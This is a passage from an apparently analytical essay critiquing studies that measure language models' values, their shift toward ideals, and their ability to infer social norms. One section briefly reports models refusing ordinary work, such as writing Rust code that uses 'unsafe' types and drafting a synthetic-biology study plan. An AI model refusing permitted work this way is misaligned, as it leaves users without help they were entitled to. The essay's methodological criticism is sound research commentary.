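Results can vary widely depending on which model does the judging. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used three models to judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent of the answers as problematic, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36 percent each. Judging compliance is a different task from naming values, but both require interpretation. Relabelling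 the same Claude conversations with another company's model would show how much the original counts depend on the labeller.

### Which values go with which tasks

Huang and colleagues also looked for values that were unusually common in particular tasks. This is keyness with values in place of words, and all the tasks together serve as the reference corpus. For each pair of a value and a task they computed an adjusted residual:

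r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p)(1 − q))

Here O is how often the value occurred in the task, and E is how often it would occur there if the value and the task were unrelated. The value's share of all the labels is p, and the task's share is q. Because they were testing 3,307 values, the researchers counted a residual as significant only if it exceeded 4.33.

"Historical accuracy" had a residual of 24.55 in conversations about controversial historical events. "Creative collaboration" had a residual of 20.73 in science fiction writing, and Huang and colleagues conclude that this association is weaker. "Healthy boundaries" stood out in relationship advice, and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics.

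That conclusion doesn't follow, because the residual, like G², grows with the amount of data. Suppose 1,500 of 1.2 million labels are "historical accuracy". If a task accounts for 1 percent of all labels, we would expect 15 occurrences there by chance, and 110 would give a residual of 24.7. If the task accounts for 10 percent, we would expect 150, and 437 would give the same residual. "Historical accuracy" is 7.3 times as common as expected in the small task but only 2.9 times in the large one.

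### Support, reframing and resistance

A further prompt asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to classify how Claude had responded to the user's values. In 35.7 percent of the conversations it found none to respond to. The last column here leaves those conversations out:

| Claude's response | Share of all subjective conversations | Share where the user expressed values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 44% |
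| Mild support | 14.5% | 23% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 5% |

Claude supported the user's values about two-thirds of the time when the user expressed any. Some of this support was only compliance with a request. Reviewers noticed that when a user asked for a persuasive post, the labeller tended to count Claude's writing it as strong support for the post's views.

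Reframing was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships. For example, a user might stress self-improvement, and Claude would respond with emotional validation. Strong resistance was most typical when users valued "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism", usually while trying to get harmful or explicit content.

### Whether refusals are better evidence

Huang and colleagues argue that Claude's values are easiest to see when it resists users. They cite the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who held that values are standards and are clearest when challenged. As evidence, they counted only the values Claude stated outright. Many of these were ethical or epistemic, such as "harm prevention" and "intellectual honesty". Claude stated values more often when it resisted users or reframed what they said.

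The prompts partly produced this result. The prompt for stated values instructed the labeller to ignore the politeness and professionalism expected of any assistant, which kept Claude's most common values off the list. The definition of strong resistance included explicitly challenging the user's values, so conversations in that category were bound to contain more explicit statements of values.

A refusal can be much stronger evidence of a model's values than a supportive answer. Suppose a model with a standard against stalking refuses 90 percent of requests to track someone's phone, and a model without one refuses 5 percent. A single refusal multiplies the odds that the model has the standard by 18. Now suppose a model that values authenticity supports a user's wish to be authentic 95 percent of the time, and a model that goes along with almost everything does so 90 percent of the time.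 It would take more than fifty supportive answers in a row to provide as much evidence as the one refusal. A refusal also resembles a sanction, because it denies the user something they wanted.

But a model may refuse a request for reasons other than a standard it has learned. Zhang and colleagues found that some larger models refused to write ordinary Rust code that used "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the programming language. Claude 4 Opus also refused to draw up a study plan for synthetic biology, and they attribute this refusal to a separate safety filter. That refusal is evidence of Anthropic's rules, not of anything the model learned.

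The refusals also mostly concern harmful or explicit content, so they don't show whether Claude would stay candid with a novelist who wants only praise. To judge how often Claude refuses, we would need to know how many similar requests it fulfilled. The researchers found values such as "sexual exploitation" and "amorality" in a few of Claude's own answers, mostly about 0.01 percent of the time, and reported them to Anthropic's safety teams as possible cases of users getting around the safeguards.

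Pushing a model to express a particular value gives a clearer test. Arora and colleagues trained models on answers that expressed a chosen value and also instructed them to express it. When the value was deception, base models expressed it more often than any other value, but instruction-tuned models most often expressed transparency and accountability. A strong habit might also survive a small amount of training, but the instruction-tuned models were departing from a direct instruction, which makes it more plausible that they had learned a standard.

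### When Claude mirrors the user

Many of the values on Claude's list may be the user's. In a second, larger sample, Huang and colleagues counted how often Claude and the user received the same label. This happened in 20.1 percent of supportive conversations, 15.3 percent of those with reframing and 1.2 percent of those with strong resistance. The extraction prompt included an instruction to look for places where Claude endorsed the user's values, so some mirroring was built into the measurement. But the count missed near-synonyms such as "self-improvement" and "personal growth".

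The rates for individual values need a baseline. When users expressed professionalism, Claude's list included it 69.1 percent of the time, but professionalism was on 22.9 percent of all the lists. For self-compassion the rate was similar, at 68.2 percent, but that value isn't among Claude's ten most common, so it appeared in at most about 5 percent of conversations overall. Claude's self-compassion therefore depends much more on the user's than its professionalism does.

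Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is appropriate responsiveness or flattery. They also acknowledge that a value may belong to the text Claude was asked to write. If Claude composes a prayer, "religious devotion" guides the wording, but Claude probably does not hold that value.

### Separating the model from its users' requests

Users choose the topics, so a difference between two models may only be a difference between their users. Claude 3 Opus appeared to resist its users far more often than newer models did. These are the rates of strong resistance:

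| Conversations | Mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjective ones | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Software development | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus remains more "values-laden" when the task is the same. Their conclusion holds for strong support in creative writing, but Opus no longer shows more resistance in either task. People seem to have used Opus more for the kinds of work that provoke resistance.

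Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, a follow-up from July 2026, deals with this problem more directly. It covers 309,815 subjective conversations, divided equally among three newer models and 20 languages. The researchers merged the original values into 339, had Claude mark each one as present or absent, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the user's own values. They then summarized the results on four axes, including one that runs from deference to caution.

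Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 towards deference. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61 percent of the time. The difference is real but small, and most of the variation is between conversations rather than between models. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four axes capture only about 15 percent of the variation left after the adjustments, and Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels.

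Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. It may have learned different conversational norms from text in each language, or Anthropic's training may have worked unevenly across languages. The counts are consistent with both explanations.

Zhang and colleagues removed the influence of users by giving twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI the same requests. They picked random pairs from the 3,307 values and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve costs. Claude models tended to express ethical responsibility, Gemini and Grok tended to express emotional depth, and OpenAI's models tended to express efficiency. These results come from the requests on which the models disagreed most, so they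 exaggerate the differences a user would normally notice.

The researchers also rewrote each request to lean towards one value or the other. They did this to make the requests harder, but the pairs could also test whether a model mirrors the user. The value favored in its responses should change with the user's leaning if the model only mirrors, but stay the same if the model has a priority of its own.

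*Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* also used trade-off questions to rank about 3,300 values, and corrected for questions worded to favour one side. Copyright protection ranked very high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not for Grok-4. All of this work takes its list of values from Claude's conversations, so the list would omit any value that Claude never expressed. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), which applies the list to debates between models, cautions that the list reflects one model family in the role of assistant.

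### What outsiders can check

Anthropic published its prompts, the list of values and their frequencies, but not the conversations. Its own researchers saw only aggregate results, and the privacy software discarded anything that occurred in just a few conversations. This filtering protects users, but it may also remove the rare violations that an auditor most wants to find.

Outsiders can reanalyse the frequencies, as *RAIL in the Wild* (2025) does. It reports that values related to privacy, accountability and some aspects of fairness are underrepresented, and suggests that Claude has room to improve. But without the conversations, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many raised a question of privacy. If few did, the count for privacy would be low even if Claude expressed that value whenever it was relevant.

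Anthropic has since described a program, Anthropic Insights, in which outside partners choose what to ask about a sample of conversations. The partners receive tallies and descriptions of groups, which they can use to test their own hypotheses, but Claude still reads the conversations and answers the open-ended questions.

Anyone can run the published prompts on WildChat and read the conversations behind each label, but it is difficult to find enough conversations in which values conflict. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) used a model to classify 10,000 English opening requests from WildChat, and the model labeled only 92 as seeking advice.

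## When a model's typical answer mixes the average with the ideal

Values can also affect answers to questions that sound purely factual. When people are asked what amount of television is normal to watch in a day, they give a different amount from the one they believe is average.

In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) divided 92 online participants into three groups. For the same 20 things, one group guessed the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and the third gave the normal amount. For television, the mean answers were 4.00 hours a day for the average, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for the normal amount, which was therefore lower than the average but higher than the ideal.

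The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 things. If the three figures came in random order, that would happen about a third of the time. Each participant answered only one kind of question, so they can't simply have averaged two of their own answers. In one of the exceptions, people thought it normal for a doctor to be 18.5 minutes late, slightly more than the 17.8 minutes others thought average.

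In another experiment, Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool called a stagnar. They showed 302 people 100 stagnars of various lengths, each for one second and with a letter grade for how well it worked. They randomly varied the best length from one participant to the next. People asked to draw a normal stagnar drew a longer one if longer stagnars had received better grades. Those asked to draw an average stagnar did not, so the grades had not simply distorted people's memory of the lengths.

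If language models behave the same way, an auditor who asks a model for a typical case will get a mixture of what writers usually do (a descriptive norm) and something closer to what they are expected to do (an injunctive norm).

### Average, ideal and sample

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, looked for this mixture in language models. For each subject they used three prompts. One asked for the average, one for the ideal, and one for the first number that came to mind, which they call a sample. They then measured how far the sample had moved from the average towards the ideal:

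shift = (average − sample) / (average − ideal)

If a model estimates the average at 3.5 hours of television and the ideal at 2, and its sample is 2.5, the shift is (3.5 − 2.5) / (3.5 − 2), or about 0.67. The sample is two-thirds of the way from the average to the ideal. A shift of 0 means the sample equals the average, and a negative shift means it is on the opposite side of the average from the ideal.

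The size of the shift is unreliable when the average and the ideal are close. In one experiment, GPT-4 gave 12.02 as the average number of car washes in a year and 12.00 as the ideal, while its sample was 3.34. The shift is 434, even though the average and the ideal differ by only 0.02. The main test therefore uses only the direction of the shift.

The researchers asked about 500 concepts, from school dropouts to electric cars. GPT-4's sample was on the ideal side of its average in 304 of 444 cases, or 68 percent, compared with about half expected by chance. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports the same tendency across 15 models. It was stronger in larger models and after instruction tuning or preference training.

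### How a favourite number can look like a value

An early version of the work, *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), covers only 36 concepts but gives GPT-4's answers to all of them. Some are very odd:

| Question | Average | Ideal | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 |
| Times checking a phone in a day | 79.4 | 22.2 | 3.6 |
| Lies in a week | 8.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
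| Computer crashes in a week | 0.6 | 0 | 3.8 |

Of the 36 samples, 28 lie between 2 and 5. People who answered the same question about calories in a 2020 psychology study gave 1,859 on average. GPT-4 seems to have produced a small number almost regardless of the question, perhaps because it was prompted to be spontaneous and told that there was no correct answer. Language models are generally unreliable at this kind of task. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin found in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* that they did worse than expected at drawing samples from a distribution.

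A model that tends to answer "3" can appear to shift towards the ideal. Most of the 36 questions concern things that people do too much, so the ideal is below the average, and most of the averages are well above 3. A small number will therefore usually fall on the ideal side of the average. GPT-4's samples fell on that side for 24 of the 36 concepts, which the researchers report as statistically significant, but a program that answered 3 to every question would have done so for 26.

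The two explanations predict different results when the average is below 3 and the ideal is lower still. A pull towards the ideal should make the sample smaller than the average, while a habit of answering 3 should make it larger. Six questions fit this description, including those on computer crashes, parking tickets and drunk driving. GPT-4's sample was larger than its average in all six.

The television example has a problem too. It comes from a run of this experiment with the randomness turned off. GPT-4's sample is 2.5 in the text of the early version but 3.5 in the table of results, and a value of 3.5 would make the shift zero.

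The habit also undermines a comparison with people. The correlation between GPT-4's shifts and those of human participants was −0.02, from which Sivaprasad and colleagues infer that the model's values differ from human ones. But if GPT-4 mostly gave the same small number, its shifts would be weak evidence of its values, and a correlation near zero would be unsurprising.

The published version only partly avoids the problem. It moves the main test to the 500 concepts, many of which have an ideal above the average, such as glasses of water drunk in a day. For these, a constant small answer would often fall below the average, away from the ideal, so it would be less likely to reach 68 percent. But the appendix lists the 500 concepts without GPT-4's answers, so readers can't check how many were close to 3. The published version also still presents the 36 older results as support.

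A medical case study in the same appendix is more convincing on this point. GPT-4 estimated recovery times for 34 lists of symptoms, one of which appears twice. Its samples ranged from 2 to about 12 and rose and fell with its averages, so it was not just repeating the same number. The sample was on the ideal side of the average 25 times, on the other side three times and equal to it six times. For abdominal pain with cramping and bloating, the average was 3.7, the ideal 2.2 and the sample 2.5. A hospital that used such samples to plan its beds would expect patients to recover sooner than they do.

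Even here, part of the effect may come from rounding. Many of the averages end in a half, while the samples are often whole numbers. In seven of the 25 cases, the sample is exactly half a unit below the average, such as 10 for an average of 10.5. Because the ideal recovery is nearly always shorter than the average, rounding down looks like a shift towards the ideal.

### Glubbing

For real subjects, nobody knows exactly which frequencies a model learned. What is common in text is also often what writers approve of, so the effects of frequency and approval are hard to separate. Sivaprasad and colleagues therefore invented a hobby called glubbing and used a design much like the stagnar experiment. They gave models a list of the hours 100 people spent glubbing, with a mean of about 45, and a grade from A+ to D- for each figure.

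In one condition, more hours of glubbing received better grades, and the prompt said doctors recommend it. In another, fewer hours received better grades, and the prompt warned of health risks. In a third, amounts near the middle received the best grades. The models then picked a number of hours, or estimated the average, a hundred times per condition.

The frequencies stay the same across the conditions while the values change. If a model's samples reflected only frequency, they should not depend on which hours had the good grades. These are the mean samples for five models, with GPT-4's randomness turned off:

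| Model | Few hours best | Middling hours best | Many hours best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.0 | 44.4 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.3 | 44.9 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.4 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1 | 44.2 | 54.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.9 | 43.8 | 54.2 |

When the models estimated the average instead, their answers stayed close to 45 in every condition. They could evidently read the frequencies correctly, as the people who drew average stagnars could, but their samples changed with the grades.

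The effect is clearer in some cases than in others. GPT-4's samples fell by more than eight hours when the grades favoured few hours but rose by only about two when they favoured many. Mixtral's samples rose slightly when the grades favoured few hours, which is the wrong direction. The researchers still mark that result as significant because their test checks only whether the samples differ from the estimated averages, regardless of direction.

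The frequencies also varied slightly between conditions, because the researchers drew new numbers for each one. In the published prompts, the list that favours many hours has a mean of 44.1 hours, and the list that favours few has a mean of 42.1. This two-hour difference could explain much of a small shift, but not GPT-4's gap of more than ten hours between conditions.

The doctors' advice changed along with the grades, which is another complication. When Sivaprasad and colleagues assigned the grades at random, they found no significant shift, which suggests that the order of the grades matters. Either way, the advice and the grades concern how good an amount is, and neither affects how common it is. The result also held when the researchers replaced "glubbing" with ten other invented words, such as "blorfing".

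Frequency still had the larger influence. After the researchers raised the mean of the list to 245 hours, the samples averaged 261 when the grades favored many hours and 241 when they favored few. (A week has only 168 hours, but the prompts don't depend on the hobby being possible.) The grades moved the samples a few percent from the list's mean.

Asking for a representative number did not remove the effect. When fewer hours earned better grades, one prompt that asked for the first number to come to mind gave a mean of 40.3 hours, about 4.5 below the estimated average. Telling the model to make sure its sample followed the distribution reduced the gap to about two hours. Using a model as a checker didn't solve the problem either. When it rated how likely each sample was to belong to the list, it tended to give higher ratings to numbers toward the end of the range that had the good grades.

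### Frequency multiplied by value

An earlier experiment with people used nearly the same design, with an invented activity called flubbing. Sivaprasad and colleagues summarize the formula that best fitted the answers. Leaving out a constant, the probability that an amount x comes to mind is

P(x) ∝ f(x) × exp(v(x))

where f(x) is how common the amount is and v(x) is how good it is. Suppose 40 and 50 hours are equally common, and the value of 50 is higher by 0.5. Since exp(0.5) is about 1.65, 50 comes to mind 1.65/2.65, or 62 percent, of the time. If 40 hours were twice as common as 50, the figure would fall to 1.65/3.65, or 45 percent.

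Ideal preference training has the same form, with the base model's probability in place of f(x) and the scaled reward in place of v(x). Raters' preference for familiar answers gives frequency more weight, but even without it, the trained model's output would combine what is common with what raters reward. This fits the finding that the pull towards the ideal grows with tuning. It can't be the whole explanation for glubbing, because the value there came from the prompt, not from raters rewarding a model for glubbing less.

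### A typical teacher

The mixture also appears when the answer isn't a number. Sivaprasad and colleagues had GPT-4 rate, on a scale from 0 to 7, short descriptions that Bear and Knobe had written for people to rate. One describes a high-school teacher who knows the material but is dull and not very fond of her job. Another describes a teacher who captivates her students and gets them into good colleges.

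| Teacher | Average | Ideal | Prototypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull but competent | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Captivating | 1.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |

GPT-4 rated the captivating teacher as far from average but highly prototypical. If a model bases the teachers in its school stories on this prototype, counting them would give a flattering picture of the profession. The count would also be a poor guide to what the model has learned about teachers, since GPT-4's ratings distinguish the prototype from the average.

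People show the same tendency. They rated a sweet grandmother who knits and tells stories as more prototypical than a sometimes grumpy one, though they considered the grumpy one more average.

### Three questions about one crime

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, the experiment in which someone witnesses a crime, separates descriptive and injunctive answers by changing only the last sentence of the prompt. The prompt describes an assault, a burglary or a fraud and who committed it, then ends with "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" or "Do you report it in that situation?" The model answers yes or no and gives a reason.

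The models nearly always said that reporting was right and that they would do it, but they predicted that people would do it in only about half the cases. In one case, a witness sees his best friend burgling a house. OpenAI's o3-mini said that reporting the friend was right because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act. When asked what people do, it said that they don't report, because loyalty may override the impulse to do so.

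The gap of roughly 40 percentage points is between shares of yes answers, not between estimates of how many people report crimes. A model whose estimate was 55 percent for every crime could answer yes each time and score 100 percent. Asking "Out of 100 witnesses, how many would report this?" would give a figure that an auditor could compare with records.

The researchers also counted words in the reasons, using a dictionary that assigns words to moral categories. Loyalty words made up a larger share when the models predicted what people do, and the reasons for the models' own choices resembled those for what is right. This method applies keyness to explanations, and it has the usual limitation that a dictionary counts "loyalty" whether the writer defends or dismisses it.

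Four annotators judged 80 of the situations to check the predictions about people, and the models' predictions agreed with them fairly well. But what people do and what they should do are evidently hard to keep apart, even in a study designed around the difference. The annotators decided whether each crime *should* be reported, so their answers can't validate a prediction about what people *do*.

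### What an auditor should ask

A model's output therefore reflects more than the frequencies it learned. Suppose a model writes a thousand office scenes in which characters usually answer emails within an hour. The scenes alone don't show whether the model learned that people reply this quickly or that they should. The auditor should ask the model for the average and ideal reply times in separate conversations. If it gives six hours as the average and one hour as the ideal, the scenes probably follow the ideal. If it gives one hour for both, the auditor can't tell which one the scenes follow.

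The results with small numbers suggest that the auditor should include subjects where the ideal is above the average as well as below it, and should check how well a constant answer would score.

A model's stated average can also be wrong. In the glubbing experiment the models were given the data, but for real subjects they rely on training text, which has gaps. GPT-4 said that the average person swears 80 times a day, while people guessed about nine. Neither figure is a measurement, so the auditor should use real records where they exist.

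Not every ideal is a norm. Ideally, computers would never crash, but nobody breaks a rule when one does. GPT-4 gave an ideal of about three loads of laundry a week, but someone who does two has done nothing wrong. A shift towards the ideal shows that value affects an answer, but not that the ideal has normative force. The auditor would also have to ask whether falling short of it is wrong or merely unfortunate.

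### Whether stated ideals guide behaviour

A more serious objection is that a stated ideal may have no effect on what a model does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, a norm that a person has adopted both guides behaviour and serves as a standard for judging it. Naming an ideal does neither, so a model can name a strict one without having to follow it. In the early experiment, GPT-4 gave an ideal of zero for 19 of the 36 concepts, including lying, swearing and honking at other drivers, while people gave a mean ideal of zero for only one.

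The glubbing result is a partial answer, because the grades changed what the models picked even though the question didn't ask for a good amount. However, a model might have taken the medical advice as a hint that the user wanted a healthy number. That would be a reasonable reading of a strange prompt, and the effect might not carry over to other tasks.

The answers to "Do you report?" are also weak evidence of behaviour, because a model can easily produce the answer that it would report a friend when the situation is hypothetical.

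A better test would give the model a job in which following the ideal is a mistake. For example, it could use the list of glubbing hours to book enough room time for the club's members. The right booking depends on how long members actually glub, not how long doctors think they should. If the model booked too little time when the best grades went to low hours, the grades would have affected a decision and not just an answer. For the crimes, researchers could have a model process a company's invoices, some with planted evidence of fraud, and give it a way to report them. A model that says reporting is right but pays a fraudulent invoice without comment has learned what people say about fraud but isn't applying it in its work.

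## Telling an enforced rule from a shared habit

When someone breaks a rule that a group cares about, the group usually responds with what social scientists call a sanction, such as correcting the person, deleting what they wrote or no longer answering them. A corpus that records sanctions contains evidence of enforcement that ordinary text lacks, because an auditor can see how people reacted to a pattern as well as how often it occurred.

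### Comments that moderators removed

Reddit is a discussion site with more than a million communities, called subreddits, whose moderators can remove comments. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet’s Hidden Rules*, inferred the norms of 100 subreddits from 2.8 million removed comments. They worked in four steps:

1. They saved comments as people posted them and checked each one again a day later. Reddit labels comments that moderators removed differently from those that authors deleted, so the researchers could tell them apart.
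2. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier on its removed comments and an equal number that moderators had left standing.
3. They ran all 100 classifiers on every removed comment. Each classifier predicted whether its own subreddit's moderators would have removed that comment.
4. They grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree. A program sorted the comments into topics, and three annotators read ten comments from each topic and named the norm they broke.

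This gave norms at three levels. The eight macro norms hold almost everywhere, since at least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicted that comments breaking them would be removed. They prohibit personal attacks, racist slurs and pornographic links, among other things. The 21 meso norms hold within groups of subreddits. One group of 22 subreddits, including those on science and history, doesn't allow jokes. The 15 micro norms are specific to individual subreddits. For example, r/askscience has a norm against high-school theories.

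Comparing removed comments with standing ones is a better way to find norms than ordinary keyness. On a basketball subreddit, both sets mention basketball, so the difference between them has more to do with what moderators reject. The comparison also turned up norms that a frequency count would not suggest. For example, moderators in some subreddits seem to remove comments that only say thank you.

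However, the norms come from classifiers' predictions, and the classifiers were not very accurate. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of removals a classifier finds with how often its removal predictions are right, was 71.4 percent. On test data that is half removals, a program that always answered "remove" would score 66.7 percent on the usual version of this measure. Some of the norms are also hard to believe. One prohibits talking about guns in a group of 43 subreddits that includes r/politics and r/news. People who argue about guns may often insult each other, so a classifier could learn to associate the topic with removal. The annotators couldn't name any norm for 32 of the 100 topics.

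A removal also shows only what moderators enforce, which may differ from what members approve of. One of the eight macro norms, for example, is against abusing or criticizing moderators.

Moderators also miss most violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that moderators removed one in twenty violating comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. They were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove politically inflammatory or misogynistic comments. The number of removals is therefore a poor guide to how often people break each norm.

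### A debate with a hidden rule

Nobody has a list of Reddit's real norms to check the inferred ones against. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reading the Room* by inventing the rules. They put a newcomer, Google's small Gemma 3 4B model, into a debate with two established members, both running OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. The three discussed 50 difficult multiple-choice questions, for several rounds each. If the newcomer's message followed the members' hidden rule, the members shared their reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. Otherwise they replied only "No response."

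The 48 rules are arbitrary so that a model can't know them from its training text. Thirty-eight concern ordinary features of a message, such as including a star symbol, writing exactly three paragraphs or opening with "Great question!" The other ten require invented words, such as "gramblix" at the start of a message or "drendal" in place of "and". The newcomer mostly watched the members talk to each other at first, then took part more and more often as the questions went on.

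As a baseline, Wynn and colleagues gave the newcomer a record of its last ten debates and no other help. It rarely followed the rule, even when the newcomer was a version of Claude Sonnet. But in the published prompt, they don't mention that a rule might exist, and they instruct the newcomer to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others won't engage. The newcomer may have failed to follow the rule because the prompt gave it no reason to look for one. They could have tested this by adding a sentence saying that a hidden rule might apply.

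The researchers then added a module, a separate model that edits the newcomer's message before the members see it. They tried four designs:

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Edits the message to match the patterns in members' conversations |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit |
| Contrastive | Compares members' conversations with messages that met refusal, and looks for the simplest rule that explains the difference |
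| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes the rule is, then revises its own guess |

Direct Edit followed the rule most often, about 61 percent of the time. The choice of model inside the module mattered as much as the design. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69 percent across the designs, while Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 nano averaged about 35 percent. Adding a symbol was fairly easy, but using a word an exact number of times was hard. Failing to infer the rule did not explain every failure. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed the rule to begin with "gramblix" 62 percent of the time, but followed the same rule with "zorbax" less than 2 percent of the time.

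### Copying the quirks

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members quirks that had no effect on who got an answer. In one debate, the rule was to include a lightning symbol, and the quirks were a star and the words "side" and "velmish". The Theory of Mind module produced a rule that required all four in every response. In another debate, where the rule required a star, the Contrastive module identified the quirk "velmish" as the required item.

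Psychologists call the copying of unnecessary actions over-imitation. The better a model followed the rule, the more quirks it tended to copy. The modules that looked at refusals copied somewhat less. Direct Edit's copying is weak evidence of a failure, because it is prompted to match the members' patterns, which include quirks. The measure can also count accidental matches, since a newcomer might write "side" in an ordinary answer about triangles.

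Copying everything is also sensible when it has no downside. If one of four features is the rule, a newcomer that uses all four always gets an answer, while one that picks a single feature at random gets an answer a quarter of the time. The newcomer could still learn which feature matters by leaving out one at a time. The modules' descriptions are more damaging than the copying because they present the quirks as requirements rather than precautions.

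Children copy unnecessary actions too, but Wynn and colleagues cite research in which preschoolers copied less when copying had a downside. To test this in models, the researchers limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave members wordy quirks, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out twelve numbered steps. They told the newcomer and the modules about the limit. Gemma 4 31B was the strongest model, but its scores for answering the questions and following the rule both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying the quirks and ran out of words.

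The limit probably didn't make the rules impossible to follow. None of the 48 listed rules requires more than 200 words, and two require fewer than 50. The detailed results include another rule that requires more than 200 words, but the models followed it only 2 percent of the time overall, so it can't explain such a large drop. The newcomer's published standard prompt already specifies fewer than 200 words.

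The long quirks could also have lowered the scores by making the rule easier to miss, even if the modules didn't copy the sonnet. A lightning symbol is harder to notice in a message that opens with fourteen lines of verse. Counting the sonnets in the newcomer's messages would show whether it kept copying them. The researchers could also have tested the long quirks without the limit, and the limit with short quirks, to find out which change lowered the scores.

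### Where dispersion helps and where it fails

A simple count should have separated the rule from the quirks. Suppose each of the two members writes ten messages. The lightning symbol appears in all twenty, but the star appears only in the ten by one member. We can apply the measure of dispersion that Gries uses to authors instead of texts. The lightning symbol then scores 0, which means it is spread perfectly evenly. The star scores log₂ 2 = 1, the highest possible value for two authors who write the same amount.

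The model called the star a requirement, even though the Theory of Mind module's prompt instructs it to look for what every member's response contains. The module pools the responses without names, but names aren't needed to detect that half of the responses lack the star.

Dispersion fails when everyone shares a habit that nobody enforces. Imagine a forum where ten regulars have written twenty posts each. Every post links to a source and ends with "Cheers". Both features have the same frequency and a perfectly even spread, and both could be equally rare on other forums. Now suppose newcomers write forty posts:

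| Newcomer's post | Posts | Posts that got an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source and "Cheers" | 10 | 9 |
| Source only | 10 | 9 |
| "Cheers" only | 10 | 1 |
| Neither | 10 | 1 |

Linking to a source raises the chance of an answer from 10 to 90 percent, while "Cheers" makes no difference. This suggests that the regulars enforce linking as a rule, whereas writing "Cheers" is only a habit they share. Their own two hundred posts could not have revealed this difference. On a real forum, newcomers who give sources may also ask better questions, so an auditor would need to compare posts that are otherwise alike.

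*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested shared habits of this kind. In its simulation, a newcomer runs errands in places such as a café, where a hidden rule might forbid using one of the doors. A red X marks anyone who breaks the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol had followed eight of the 50 rules perfectly, so the researchers tested it on those eight again. This time they gave every other character an extra habit, such as pausing after every step, that never drew a red X. The model still scored 100 percent on six of the eight.

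This is a better result than those in the debates, but the test was easier. The researchers chose rules that the model had already mastered, and the prompt said that a social norm might apply. The score also depends only on whether the model finishes the errand without breaking the rule, so a model that copied the pauses could still get full marks. Li and colleagues report that the model never mistook the habit for the rule, though in one of the two failures it took the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing.

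Across all 50 rules, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 44 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent when it was told the rule. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 55 percent, but 43 percent of the rules in its final descriptions were not enforced. The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from other characters' violations, and hardly at all from seeing others act without penalty. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that characters had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves break this rule without a red X, and dropped the rule only after receiving a red X itself.

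In that simulation, one unpunished violation is enough to refute a supposed rule, because every violation of a real rule is punished. On Reddit, one unpunished violation would prove very little. If moderators remove one violating comment in twenty at random, the chance that n violations all survive is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent only when n reaches 59.

### People as pattern completers

Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate well but can't tell which behaviour a group enforces. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) argues that people, too, act by completing learned patterns. It models a person's mind as something like a language model with a memory, which works out what someone like that person does in a given kind of situation.

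In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she will probably take the banana. The ban is an explicit norm, which she can put into words and must recall for it to affect her. If the choice is between an apple and a plate, she needs no reminder that plates are inedible, because her network already contains that knowledge. Implicit norms, such as how far to stand from a stranger, are likewise stored in long-term memory, in the network's weights. People follow them automatically without being able to state them precisely. With enough repetition, an explicit norm can become implicit.

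Leibo and colleagues also define norms by sanctions. They call a behaviour normative if it is supported by a conventional pattern of approval or disapproval among people who are mostly strangers. But they treat a sanction as information rather than as a reward or punishment. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister never hears it, but your friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave.

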